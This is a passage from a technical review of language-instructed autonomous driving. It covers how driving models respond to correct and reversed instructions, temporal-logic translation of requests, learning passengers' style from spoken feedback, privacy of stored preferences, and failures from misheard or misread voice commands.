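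The researchers also tested whether the extra driving was related to the instructions. They trained a model to pick the right instruction from 100 candidates using video of part of a drive. It was right 13.9 per cent of the time with the first five seconds and 23.1 per cent with the whole window. A guess based only on the length of the window was right 2.7 per cent of the time. So some of what the instructions describe becomes visible only later in the drive.

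### Correct, unrelated and reversed instructions

The researchers then ran four driving models without further training. These were OpenEMMA, NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2.0, and AutoVLA, which builds its paths from a fixed set of feasible movements. Each model planned five seconds of driving from the start of the window or a few seconds after it. It planned four times from the same sensor data: with no instruction, the correct one, one from another drive, and one reversed by a rule that, for example, changed "right lane" to "left lane". The table gives the average displacement error in metres over 4,315 instructions.

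| Model | Correct | Unrelated | Reversed | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenEMMA | 3.307 | 3.359 | 3.340 | 3.342 |
| AutoVLA | 2.784 | 2.846 | 2.872 | 2.663 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 2.100 | 2.106 | 2.081 | 1.979 |
| Alpamayo 2.0 | 1.834 | 1.816 | 1.858 | 1.451 |

The models did little better with the correct instruction than with the wrong ones. The largest advantage over an unrelated instruction was 2.2 per cent, for AutoVLA, and Alpamayo 2.0 did slightly better with the unrelated one. Three of the four models were most accurate with no instruction.

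A model that understands instructions may still make similar errors with correct and wrong ones. A good driver told to turn left in half a minute may do the same thing for the next five seconds as one told to turn right. The rise in error compared with no instruction is harder to justify, because a request about a later part of the journey should barely change the present plan. Alpamayo 2.0's error rose by 26.4 per cent with the correct instruction, perhaps partly because its default settings strengthen the effect of text.

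### Strengthening the instruction

Perhaps the words simply had too little influence. To test this, the researchers varied Alpamayo 2.0's guidance weight, which multiplies the effect of an instruction as described earlier, and kept the model's written reasoning and random noise fixed. They measured how far apart the paths for the original and reversed instructions were, averaged over ten moments $t_k$ in the five seconds:

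$$S=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=1}^{10}\lVert\hat p^{\text{orig}}(t_k)-\hat p^{\text{rev}}(t_k)\rVert$$

This separation rose from 0.219 metres at a weight of 1 to 0.533 metres at the default of 3 and 0.679 metres at 4. Raising the weight almost automatically increases the separation, which would reach 0.66 metres at the default if it grew in proportion to the weight.

Whether the paths moved the right way matters more. The researchers found 851 instructions that asked only for a single left or right turn. They could match 612 of these to a turn in the recording, but only 4.4 per cent of those turns, or about 27, began within five seconds. For the 612 matched instructions, they checked whether the predicted path ended at least a metre towards the requested side. At the default weight, it did so 49.3 per cent of the time with the instruction and 48.0 per cent without it.

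With so few turns, a gap of 1.3 percentage points is probably a difference of one or two predictions. The result is therefore no evidence that the instruction helped, but the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect.

A second check used 129 instructions for which the human driver had moved at least a metre towards the requested side within five seconds. Three predictions for each instruction gave 387 attempts at each weight. An attempt succeeded if the original and reversed instructions each moved the path towards the side they requested, and none succeeded at any weight. Some reversed requests were probably impossible because there was no road on that side, but this is unlikely to explain every failure.

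### Preparing for a turn and turning too early

To find out how far ahead the instructions applied, the researchers searched the recordings for the first turn, stop or straight crossing that each one mentioned, and found a match for 2,161 instructions. These manoeuvres began a median of 24.6 seconds after the moment of prediction, which is about 200 metres of driving at 30 kilometres an hour. Only 9.8 per cent began within the five-second horizon.

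The dataset doesn't record when a passenger speaks, so this gap doesn't measure how far ahead passengers make their requests. The windows start at random, and a real passenger might have spoken well after the first frame. As with doScenes, annotators could also write with hindsight, and not every instruction got a second review. But a long gap is realistic, because the passenger in Martinez-Sanchez and Greer's recordings also tended to speak well before the manoeuvre.

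A request for a later turn can still affect the present, because a driver may need to change lanes or slow down well before the junction. To study this, the researchers took 1,483 requests for turns and compared the car's predicted heading under the original instruction, $\theta^{\text{orig}}$, with its heading under the reversed one, $\theta^{\text{rev}}$:

$$R=d\,(\theta^{\text{orig}}-\theta^{\text{rev}})$$

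Here $d$ is 1 for a left turn and −1 for a right turn, so a positive $R$ means the words shifted the path towards the requested side. The published table gives no unit for the angles, so only their relative sizes are informative.

| Time until the recorded turn | AutoVLA | Alpamayo 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 s | +0.818 | +0.006 |
| 5–10 s | +0.546 | −0.080 |
| 10–30 s | +0.282 | +0.051 |
| 30–60 s | +0.267 | +0.025 |
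| Over 60 s | +0.199 | +0.057 |

AutoVLA responded most strongly just before the turn, which is sensible, but it still responded about a quarter as strongly when the turn was more than a minute away. OpenEMMA and Alpamayo 1.5 showed little consistent response at any distance.

AutoVLA's early response could be preparation for a left turn, such as moving into the left lane and continuing along the road, or a mistake, such as steering into the first side street on the left. The two can look the same in an average heading, and the researchers don't claim that AutoVLA turned too early. A test would have to check whether the path stays on the current road, especially at junctions before the intended one, because a car in a city will often pass several in the minute before its turn.

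### Translating a request into temporal logic

Robotics researchers have a well-developed way to write down requests with "until" and "then". Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for stating what must be true over time, with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". For the motorway request, let $s$ mean that the car is in its original lane, $p$ that it has passed the construction, $e$ that it is in the exit lane and $x$ that it has passed the exit. With $\mathcal U$ for "until" and $\neg$ for "not", the request becomes

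$$(s\;\mathcal U\;p)\;\wedge\;(\neg x\;\mathcal U\;e)$$

The first half of the formula keeps the car in its lane until it passes the construction, and the second half requires it to reach the exit lane before it passes the exit. The formula doesn't need to specify the order, because the car can't be in both lanes at once.

Software can convert such a formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving from one to the next. The automaton here needs four states: staying in the lane, moving over, success and failure. The system stores the current state, which provides the record that AD-H lacks. It can then use that state to choose between staying in the lane and moving over, even when the same empty road is in view.

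However, the formula is a literal translation of the passenger's request, and in LTL the event after "until" has to happen. If workers have already cleared the cones and $p$ depends on the car seeing them, the car cannot satisfy the formula, even though the passenger would still want the exit.

*Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents Lang2LTL, a system that automates the translation. One language model finds the phrases that refer to places, and the system matches each to a landmark on a map. The system then replaces the landmarks with letters before a second model translates the sentence, so the second model doesn't need to have seen the place names before. Lang2LTL translated 81.83 per cent of commands correctly on maps of 21 cities that were new to it.

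A four-legged robot then used Lang2LTL indoors. It handled 52 commands correctly, including 12 impossible ones, which it aborted. A system that writes Python code handled 23 of the 52 correctly. The comparison may favour Lang2LTL, because the paper also mentions failed translations, so the 52 may include only its successes. Lang2LTL picks at random between two branches of the same café. It also needs its landmarks to be on a map, and maps usually don't show roadworks or buses.

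Two newer translators address limited computing power and safety rules, which a car would also have to handle. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) presents a translator light enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. It builds each formula by choosing from fixed options instead of writing text, so the grammar is always valid, though the meaning may still be wrong. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that translates multi-step driving directions and checks whether the formula permits anything the safety rules forbid. If it does, a language model receives the counterexample and revises the formula. This can make the formula safe, but the revised version may no longer express what the passenger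 wanted.

*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) points out that a robot's plan built from a formula is correct only if the instruction was translated correctly, the formula's terms were matched to the right objects, and the model of the robot's actions is accurate. If the car mistakes a parked lorry for the construction, it will follow the formula correctly but change lanes in the wrong place.

Driving researchers have also used temporal logic, but for other purposes. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023), a language model writes controllers for tasks such as turning right at a traffic light, and software checks them against traffic rules written as formulas. No published test appears to have translated a passenger's multi-stage request into LTL and had a car carry it out, even in simulation.

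### Tracking progress in a driving simulator

*Open-Ended Instruction Realization with LLM-Enabled Multi-Planner Scheduling in Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests a simpler kind of task memory in closed-loop driving. A language model breaks a request into an ordered list of steps drawn from five basic behaviours: keeping the lane, changing left, changing right, accelerating and braking. It then writes a script with a trigger for each switch between behaviours, such as a gap of more than 20 metres. Ordinary planners drive the car while the script checks for the triggers.

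The researchers describe progress with a counter $k_t$, the number of behaviours completed by time $t$. If $C_i$ is the set of situations in which behaviour $i$ counts as complete and $s_t$ is the current situation, then

$$k_{t+1}=\begin{cases}k_t+1 & \text{if } s_{t+1}\in C_{k_t+1}\\ k_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The counter can't go backwards, so the car can't repeat a finished step. In the nuPlan simulator, the system carried out 84 per cent of requests. A comparison system that repeatedly asked the same language model what to do next carried out 51 per cent, even though it gave the model a history of past actions. It sometimes ignored that history and made redundant lane changes. This suggests that a stored script is more reliable than repeatedly asking a language model to work out its place in the task, but the researchers built the comparison system themselves.

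A script could express the motorway request if it had a trigger for the end of the construction. But the benchmark covers only short-term instructions, so it doesn't show whether a script would still be right several minutes later.

Jev-AD, a system from November 2026 described in *Jev with Foresight* (Qu, Chen and Labi, 2026), stores only the active command, and anything new that the passenger says replaces it. If a passenger asked for the motorway manoeuvre and then said "a bit slower, please", the system would drop the request to take the exit. A fast decision model picks an action every half second and, while a lane-change request is active, also estimates the probability that the car has completed it. The request ends once that probability reaches 50 per cent. In simulated traffic, the car completed 84.6 per cent of feasible lane changes. It averaged 1.23 changes per run, so it sometimes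 moved over more than once.

End-to-end models get less explicit help with tracking stages. LMDrive has its flag for a completed instruction, and Shao and colleagues tested it on routes where they had merged a tenth of the consecutive instructions into longer ones. The driving score fell from 36.2 to 34.0, about the same as the variation between runs. This small drop is weak evidence that LMDrive can track stages, because most of the instructions were still single steps. LMDrive was also among the models that failed every ordered visit in the tests by You and colleagues.

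Since doPlan and the script-based system both build on nuPlan, researchers could run long passenger instructions in closed loop and check each stage as it happens. But the simulator doesn't generate camera images, so this would work for planners that receive a list of surrounding objects but not for models like Alpamayo.

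## Verbal feedback and personal driving style

A request like "slow down" applies to the current trip, and the car can discard it afterwards. "You always brake too late" is feedback about a habit, so it should also change how the car brakes on future trips. The wording doesn't always show which kind the passenger means, since "too fast" might refer to one bend or to every bend.

To learn from such remarks, a car needs a feedback loop:

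1. The passenger comments on the driving.
2. A language model interprets the comment, for instance as a wish for earlier and softer braking.
3. The system changes a setting or its driving policy.
4. It stores a record of the comment and the change.
5. On the next trip, it retrieves the record and applies it before the passenger has to complain again.

*Drive as You Speak* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2023) proposed giving a language model a memory of each driver's past trips and preferences. In its example, a driver on an Indiana highway asks to overtake a vehicle 8 metres ahead at 96 kilometres an hour. GPT-4 received a written description of the traffic and produced a nine-step plan. The paper suggested that GPT-4 could also use a memory to account for the speeds and following distances the driver had found comfortable before. The memory was only a proposal, and no car carried out the plan.

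### Talk2Drive

Cui and colleagues then built the whole loop into a 2019 Lexus. Their system, Talk2Drive, treats speech after the spoken keyword "command" as a request to carry out now, and speech after "evaluate" as feedback on how it handled an earlier request.

For a request, Whisper turns the speech into text $I$. GPT-4, running in the cloud, combines this with the inputs described earlier: the developers' message $S$, the description $C$ of the surroundings, which here includes the weather and speed limit, and the person's history $H$. It returns a short program $P$. After the trip, the system adds the person's feedback $F$ to the history:

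$$P=f(I,S,C,H),\qquad H\leftarrow H\cup\{(I,P,F)\}$$

The program sets a target speed and two parameters that determine how far ahead on the path the steering controller aims. Ordinary driving software then controls the car. Before the program runs, one check confirms that its format is valid, and another blocks settings such as a speed above the limit. Other researchers later studied the safety of the code itself.

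The history is plain text, with a separate profile for each user. One sample entry has the command "I'm on my way to the urgent care" and the evaluation "A little bit too fast." GPT-4 drives differently next time only because its prompt now includes that entry, and the model itself doesn't change. If a person's responses to similar commands differ, the most recent one takes priority.

### Field tests and takeovers

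Seven licensed drivers, with an average age of 27, tried the system on a proving ground's highway track and intersection, and in a stadium car park. They gave commands at three levels of directness. "Can you drive faster?" is direct, "You are driving too conservatively" is a strong hint, and "I feel a bit motion-sick right now" is a mild one. For comparison, they also drove with a system that reacted to keywords such as "accelerate" and "left". They were not told which system was active.

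The main measure was the takeover rate, or how often the driver took control because the car's driving was unsatisfactory. The ranges below cover the three levels of directness.

| Scenario | Keyword system | Talk2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.33–0.77 | 0.07–0.31 |
| Intersection | 0.33–0.71 | 0.11–0.29 |
| Car park | 0.07–0.67 | 0–0.24 |

Talk2Drive cut the takeover rate by at least 56.3 per cent in every case. It eliminated takeovers in two cases, both in the car park, but the keyword system's rate in one of these was only 0.07.

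Much of this improvement probably comes from understanding language rather than learning about the person. A keyword system can't act on "I feel a bit motion-sick", whoever says it. The memory test is more relevant to personal style. Three drivers used Talk2Drive in the car park with and without its memory, and took over when they disliked the speed it chose. With the memory, the takeover rate fell from 0.14 to 0.07 for the first driver, from 0.23 to 0.08 for the second and from 0.29 to 0.18 for the third. The paper highlights the 0.07, which is the lowest of the three rates.

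A takeover is a useful signal because it takes some effort and happens at a definite moment. But people differ in how much they tolerate before they act, and a low takeover rate shows only that the driving was bearable. A passenger in the back seat of a driverless car has no pedal to press, so they can't take over, and they might feel sick during a drive that a person at the wheel would find acceptable.

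Small tests with a driver present can't establish safety either. Dangerous mistakes may be too rare to appear in a few dozen short drives, and when the driver steps in, nobody finds out what the car would have done. These tests also don't show whether the memory still helps after months of comments.

The intersection results also show why satisfaction can't be the only goal. When drivers' commands implied not yielding, the shortest time to collision was 0.89 to 1.04 seconds, depending on how direct the command was. This is below the researchers' safety threshold of 1.5 seconds. Human drivers who didn't yield also fell below the threshold, at 1.14 seconds, so the car was closely reproducing a risky style.

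### A model that runs in the car

GPT-4 took 1.2 to 1.8 seconds to answer Talk2Drive's requests and needed a mobile connection. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2024) removed the need for a connection in *On-Board Vision-Language Models for Personalized Autonomous Vehicle Motion Control* by running a much smaller model on a computer in the Lexus. They compressed the model, a version of Qwen-VL with about 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned it on driving scenes with aggressive, moderate and conservative instructions. It receives a camera image as well as the person's words, so it can drive more cautiously in rain or at night.

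The model outputs six numbers. Three set how strongly the speed controller reacts to the gap between the car's actual and intended speed ($K_p$), to a gap that persists ($K_i$) and to a change in the gap ($K_d$). The other three set how the steering controller weighs sideways error ($W_l$) and heading error ($W_h$) against the effort of steering and changing speed ($W_s$). If a passenger asks for a smoother ride, the model might lower $K_p$ and raise $W_s$. But a separate planner chooses the path and the intended speed, so changing these numbers can't directly fulfil a request like "leave more room behind the lorry".

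Seven people tested the system on a track, making each trip once with it and once with a standard controller on default settings. The counts below are inferred from the published percentages. They add up to 105 pairs of trips, which would match seven people each giving five instructions in each of three driving situations.

| Instruction | Takeovers, default controller | Takeovers, on-board model |
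|---|---|---|
| Level 1, direct | 19.44% (7 of 36) | 5.56% (2 of 36) |
| Level 2, moderately direct | 12.12% (4 of 33) | 6.06% (2 of 33) |
| Level 3, indirect | 36.11% (13 of 36) | 8.33% (3 of 36) |

The overall drop from 24 takeovers to seven is substantial, but the 50 per cent reduction at the second level is a difference of only two takeovers. The default controller also did not take instructions into account, so it was an easy system to beat.

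The on-board memory works differently from Talk2Drive's. It stores each instruction with a description of the scene, the six numbers and the person's feedback. When a new instruction arrives, it retrieves the few entries with the most similar instructions. In a test with three people, the takeover rate was 44.44 per cent with the default controller, 24.44 per cent with the model alone and 6.67 per cent with the model and its memory.

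This is the strongest result for stored feedback on a real car, but it doesn't quite show that the system learned individual tastes. The researchers added the memory partly because a small model reasons less well than a large one, and worked examples can help a small model no matter who they come from. Giving each person somebody else's memory would separate the two effects. If takeovers stayed low, the benefit would come more from having examples than from matching them to the person.

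The model took between 1.6 and 2 seconds to respond, compared with about 5 to 6 seconds for GPT-4o. At 50 kilometres an hour, a car travels up to 27 metres while the model responds. This delay is acceptable for adjusting the driving style, since the controllers keep running on their old settings meanwhile, but it is far too long for avoiding a collision.

### What the car keeps about its passengers

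Running the model in the car can also keep stored preferences out of the cloud. Talk2Drive stores its history in the vehicle but sends it to the cloud as part of the prompt with every request. The on-board system transcribes speech locally and keeps a separate database for each user, so what users say doesn't have to leave the car.

Local storage solves only part of the privacy problem. The sample entry about urgent care records a medical visit along with a preferred speed, and anyone with access to the car's memory could read it. Other entries might reveal that somebody is often late for work or gets carsick. In a shared or hired car, the next user or the fleet operator might have that access. The microphone also picks up passengers who never agreed to have a profile.

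A car could store less by keeping only the resulting setting, such as "following gap 2 seconds", and deleting the passenger's words. The car would then have no record that the passenger wanted a larger gap because of rain, and could not explain where the setting came from. A short summary that the passenger can read, correct and delete would be a reasonable compromise, although neither the Talk2Drive tests nor the on-board tests included one.

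### Making "more gently" into numbers

Passengers often give feedback in words without a fixed meaning. *STAGE* (2026), which describes a model for personal driving styles, gives "drive a bit faster" as an example of a subjective command. It treats aggressiveness as a continuous scale instead of a few categories. A scale allows finer adjustments, but the system still has to determine how far to move along it.

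Suppose a passenger says "more gently" while the car is following another vehicle at 72 kilometres an hour, or 20 metres per second. In this invented example, the system responds by adding half a second to the following gap and cutting its maximum acceleration by 30 per cent. For each setting $\theta$, fixed limits apply to the requested value $\theta_{\text{req}}$:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\min\big(\theta_{\max},\,\max(\theta_{\min},\,\theta_{\text{req}})\big)$$

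| Setting | Fixed limits | Before | After one request | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following gap | 1.2–2.5 s | 1.5 s | 2.0 s | 2.5 s |
| Distance at 72 km/h | 24–50 m | 30 m | 40 m | 50 m |
| Maximum acceleration | 0.8–2.5 m/s² | 2.0 m/s² | 1.4 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² |
| Time from 0 to 72 km/h | 8–25 s | 10 s | 14 s | 25 s |

After the third request, both settings are at their limits. Without those limits, the gap would be 3 seconds and the acceleration just under 0.7. Emergency braking isn't in the table because no passenger comment should be able to weaken it.

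A longer following distance lets the car brake more gently. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 20 metres per second when the one ahead brakes to a stop at 4 metres per second squared, and the car reacts one second later. If the car was following at 30 metres, it has 60 metres left to stop in and must brake at 3.3 metres per second squared. At 40 metres, 2.9 is enough. The car should also open the gap gradually, for example by driving 1 metre per second slower than the vehicle ahead for ten seconds. In dense traffic, however, a larger gap can make the ride less gentle, because other drivers may move into it and force the car to brake again.

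*Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora, 2026) presents a planner that makes this kind of adjustment from comments such as "I am feeling dizzy". The planner compares many possible movements and favours those with the lowest cost. A language model rates the importance of six parts of that cost from 1 to 10, including smooth acceleration, steady steering and low collision risk. It then describes the change in everyday language and, like the system by Braoui and colleagues, waits for the passenger to confirm it. However, the passenger may not know how "smoother braking" will feel, even from a clear description.

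The planner has a very large penalty for movements whose estimated chance of collision is above a set threshold, and the language model can't alter it. Below the threshold, collision risk is one of the six adjustable parts. The system divides each rating $\lambda_i$ by the average rating $\bar\lambda$ to get the weight:

$$\omega_i=\hat\omega_i\,\frac{\lambda_i}{\bar\lambda}$$

Here $\hat\omega_i$ is a standard value chosen by experts. If all six ratings are 5 and the language model raises the rating for smooth acceleration to 10, the average rises to 5.83 and the other five weights, including the one for collision risk, fall by 14 per cent. A request for comfort can therefore make the car accept small risks slightly more readily, unless the language model also raises the rating for collision risk. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues tested the system only in simulation.

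*RESPOND* (2025) turns a driver's comment into a stored rule, such as accelerating when the risk ahead is below 0.6 on the system's scale. Personal rules take priority only while the overall risk is below 0.75, so a passenger who likes a sporty ride gets one on an open road but not in dangerous traffic.

### Moods, habits and other passengers

One comment is weak evidence of a lasting preference. Somebody who asks for speed on the way to the airport may want a quiet ride home, but Talk2Drive gives the most recent response priority. Let $\theta_n$ be the stored setting after $n$ trips and $x_n$ the setting the passenger asked for on the latest trip. A more cautious system could move only part of the way:

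$$\theta_{n+1}=\theta_n+\alpha\,(x_n-\theta_n)$$

With $\alpha=1$, the latest request replaces everything before it. If a passenger normally prefers a gap of 2 seconds but asks for 1.2 seconds on one hurried trip, the next trip starts at 1.2 seconds, compared with 1.84 seconds for $\alpha=0.2$. But if the passenger's preference has changed, five trips with the same request at $\alpha=0.2$ move the setting only about two thirds of the way to the new value. The update should therefore be larger after a phrase such as "you always" or "from now on" than after "hurry up".

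The car could also look for signs of how a passenger feels. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, reported on field studies with 144 participants in automated vehicles in real traffic, and found breathing, camera and voice measurements practical and reliable for inferring passengers' emotions. But a passenger may be tense because of a phone call, and a system that learns from tension alone would wrongly attribute it to the driving. Breathing, camera and voice data are also more intimate than a stored comment.

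*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a controller that learns each passenger's preferences from emotion signals and estimates of motion sickness, with separate safety supervision. The average emotional state of its simulated passengers improved in seven of nine scenarios, with no collisions. The method struggled with passengers whose reactions have a threshold, such as someone who feels fine until braking reaches a certain strength and then feels ill. It uses a weighted sum of preferences, which represents such sudden changes poorly.

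Thresholds also make it harder to deal with passengers who disagree. If one wants a gap of 1.2 seconds and the other 2.4, the average of 1.8 could still leave the second passenger feeling sick while only making the first less impatient. A sensible rule might first protect the passenger who would suffer most, then save time within that limit. None of the systems described here has such a rule. Talk2Drive and the on-board system both keep separate profiles, but that doesn't determine whose profile applies when two people are in the car.

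A car's driving style also affects people outside it. *A Framework for Human-Reason-Aligned Trajectory Evaluation in Automated Vehicles* (2025) scores how a car overtakes a cyclist from three points of view, which start with equal weight. The driver wants to save time, the cyclist wants enough room, and a policymaker wants the car to obey the rules. The cyclist can't give the car feedback, so a system that learns only from its occupants would gradually neglect the cyclist's interests.

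### Profiles and instructions in Drive My Way

*Drive My Way* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate inputs for lasting habits and immediate wishes. Thirty people filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving, then drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. The researchers used these data to adapt SimLingo, the vision-language-action model described earlier.

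They first trained one network to turn a driver's written profile into a vector $p_m$, and another to turn a stretch of that person's driving into a vector $b_m$. Training brings the two vectors for the same person together and pushes different people apart, by minimising

$$L_m=-\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(p_m,b_m)/\tau)}{\sum_j\exp(\mathrm{sim}(p_j,b_m)/\tau)}$$

where $\mathrm{sim}$ measures similarity and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates drivers. After training, the profile alone is enough to place a new user near people who drive in a similar way.

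The driving model receives this vector together with the camera image, the route and an instruction such as "I'm in a rush". It first works out a basic action and then adds a personal correction to the speed and steering. The researchers trained the correction by reinforcement learning. To learn habits, the model got a higher reward for actions closer to the person's own. To learn instructions, it got a reward that combines safety, efficiency and comfort:

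$$R=w_sR_{\text{safety}}+w_eR_{\text{efficiency}}+w_cR_{\text{comfort}}$$

The three weights, the preferred speed, the comfort limits and the shortest acceptable time to collision all depend on the scene and the instruction. GPT-5 proposed the values within set bounds, and experts reviewed them. An aggressive instruction therefore permits a smaller safety margin, which makes the driving style recognisable but also riskier.

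On Bench2Drive, with each run ending at the first collision, the results were as follows.

| Instruction | SimLingo, speed | Drive My Way, speed | Drive My Way, distance to vehicle ahead | Drive My Way, routes completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 7.66 m/s | 7.72 m/s | 26.4 m | 67.4% |
| Neutral | 7.37 m/s | 6.34 m/s | 27.6 m | 71.0% |
| Conservative | 7.21 m/s | 6.18 m/s | 30.1 m | 71.6% |

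Drive My Way was 25 per cent faster with aggressive instructions than with conservative ones, compared with 6 per cent for SimLingo. Most of that difference comes from driving more slowly when asked to. With fixed reward weights, the speed hardly depended on the instruction.

The profile also affects what an instruction means. In emergency-braking scenarios, an aggressive instruction raised the average speed from 5.39 to 6.34 metres per second with a cautious driver's profile, and from 8.06 to 9.58 with a faster driver's. The cautious driver's "aggressive" speed was therefore still below the faster driver's normal speed, which is a sensible way to interpret a vague word. But the faster driver's driving score fell from 95.1 to 84.0.

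To test the model on new users, the researchers left five of the 30 people out of the preference training. They grouped all the drivers by style and checked how often the model's driving matched the right group. For two of the unseen users, it did so on 83 per cent of test routes, compared with 92 per cent for two who were included in the training. An earlier method scored 25 and 33 per cent for the same unseen users. Ten evaluators also rated how closely the model's driving resembled each person's own. The ratings for the two unseen users were 7.8 and 8.0 out of 10.

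The 83 per cent figure represents ten of 12 routes, with three routes in each of four types of scenario. Matching the right group is also easier than matching an individual. The system has no equivalent of "evaluate". It learns from a questionnaire and past driving, so telling it "you always brake too late" wouldn't update the profile. Wang and colleagues have tested it only in CARLA.

A system can also start with a new user without a stored profile. *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025) describes a system that learns from passengers' stated preferences and uses recorded human driving to rule out unpromising styles early. In simulation, it found a suitable style faster and gave a more pleasant ride during learning.

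### Whether people want a car that learns

Drive My Way assumes that people want the car to drive as they do, but the evidence is mixed. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which drivers preferred a style like their own and two in which they preferred a more defensive one. It therefore recommends learning from how people correct the car while it is driving.

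Their own system, from Porsche, controls only speed and learns from the pedals and the speed lever, not from speech. Because drivers tend to react late and then overcorrect, the system shifts each pedal correction to an earlier point on the road and averages the new speed with the original. It applies the change only at that location, since earlier research found that drivers intervene at particular bends rather than at every similar one.

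In a motion simulator, 43 drivers compared the adaptive system with the standard one. Average satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5. Of the drivers, 34 preferred the adaptive version and six preferred the standard one. The share of driving time with a pedal or speed correction fell from 54.68 to 22.97 per cent. All participants used the standard system first, so practice may account for some of the difference. They were also company staff who regularly used driver-assistance systems.

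Several drivers liked the adapted speeds better but still rated the adaptive system lower overall, because it didn't tell them what it was doing. Others were irritated that the car had learned from an accidental correction and that this was hard to undo. Both complaints would apply equally to a car that learned from speech.

Surveys suggest that people want some personalisation but also want to control it. In *What's Happening* (2025), 17 of 30 participants said that personalised settings would increase their trust and satisfaction, though their comments were mostly about how the car communicates, such as visual alerts for a person with impaired hearing. In *I don't like things where I do not have control* (2025), how much autonomy people accepted depended heavily on the driving situation.

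Zepf, Stampf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Informed Autonomy Design*, asked 126 licence holders, nearly all in Germany, how independently a car should perform 14 functions. The scale had five levels: 0 (the user acts without help), 1 (the system makes a suggestion), 2 (it acts after approval), 3 (it acts unless the user objects) and 4 (it simply acts). The average rating was 1.73 for changing the driving mode, 1.48 for overtaking and 2.77 for providing a weather update. The participants answered as drivers and were not given a specific situation, so passengers in a driverless car might answer differently. Still, the preference for approval suits stored feedback well. For example, after the third complaint about late braking, the car could ask, "Shall I always brake earlier for you?" and save the change only if the passenger says yes.

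## Misheard, impossible and unsafe requests

A car can wait for its passenger's approval before it saves a new braking habit, but it may have only seconds to transcribe, interpret and act on a request about the road ahead. Even if it understands the request correctly, the request may be impossible, illegal or dangerous. Software can check for each of these problems, but every check also raises false alarms. These can be as minor as asking a passenger to repeat a sentence or as serious as refusing to stop for somebody who is about to be sick.

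In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (June 2026) looked for such failures by running the published code of Talk2Drive, the voice-control system described earlier. They spoke 30 commands, ten each for a highway, an intersection and a car park, into a laptop's noise-cancelling microphone. Whisper transcribed the speech, and a language model chose a script for the car to run. They tested four language models this way, with Talk2Drive's memory switched off. They wanted to find out which failures can happen, not how often they happen on the road.

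### Misheard words

The usual measure of transcription quality is the word error rate,

$$\mathrm{WER}=\frac{S+D+I}{N}$$

where $S$, $D$ and $I$ are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and $N$ is the number of words the person said. The average was between 9 and 17 per cent in the four runs. Whisper did the transcription every time, but the researchers spoke the commands afresh for each model. The models therefore received different text, and some of the differences between them come from the microphone.

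The word error rate can exceed 100 per cent. In one run, Whisper transcribed "I want to leave easily after the event" as ten words of Welsh. Correcting the transcript to the original eight English words takes nine edits, so the error rate was 112.5 per cent, the highest in the tests. The system still correctly chose the script for leaving the car park, presumably because its instructions for that scenario offered few other options.

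The command "Slow down and move to the right lane" once produced an empty transcript, and the system chose a lane change to the left. In another run, "You drive too aggressively" was transcribed without its first word, which turned a complaint into an order. The system picked its script for adjusting speed, but the published results don't show whether it raised or lowered the speed.

Software could catch the empty transcript and the Welsh one by rejecting text that is blank, in an unexpected language or rated as doubtful by the recogniser. When it rejects a valid request, the passenger has to repeat it. That is a minor inconvenience once, but people with strong accents or speech impairments would probably face it on most trips. "Drive too aggressively" would pass all of these checks because it is fluent English. To catch it, the car would have to state what it is about to do and wait for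 an answer, as the system by Braoui and colleagues does.

### Misread meanings

The car can also choose the wrong action even when the transcript is correct. Asked to "please speed up" on the highway, all four models chose a lane change to the left. Three of the four responded to "The front vehicle is weird" by moving to the right. When told "Slow down and move to the right lane", one model chose only to adjust the speed.

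Feakins and colleagues compared each model's choice with the one made by Talk2Drive's keyword rules. GPT-5.2 agreed with the rules on 21 of 30 commands and GPT-3.5 Turbo on 17, with the other two models in between. These counts measure agreement rather than accuracy. For example, the models and the rules both answered "please speed up" with a lane change, a doubtful choice that still counted in the models' favor.

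One possible check compares the type of action with the type of request. If the passenger mentioned only speed and the proposed script moves the car sideways, the car should ask before running it. This would sometimes delay a sensible decision, because changing lanes may be the only way to go faster behind a slow lorry. The car would then ask an unnecessary question, and a gap in traffic might close while the passenger answers.

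### Late responses

The table shows the time from the end of the command to the chosen script, and how far a car would travel during the longest delay.

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Distance at 50 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 64 m |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 63 m |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 73 m |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s (language model only) | 105.1 s | 1.5 km |

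Gemini 3 Flash Preview reasons at length before it answers. The researchers also tried Gemini 3 Pro Preview, but gave up because it was too slow. They conclude that such models are entirely unsuitable for cars, which is a broad claim to base on two preview models in one set-up. A slow model could still adjust the following distance while other software drives, though it would be too slow for an urgent request such as "turn right here".

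To avoid acting on a request too late, the system can record when and where the passenger spoke, discard the request if the car has passed the relevant place, and check the traffic again just before acting. If it discards a request the car could still have carried out, the passenger has to ask again.

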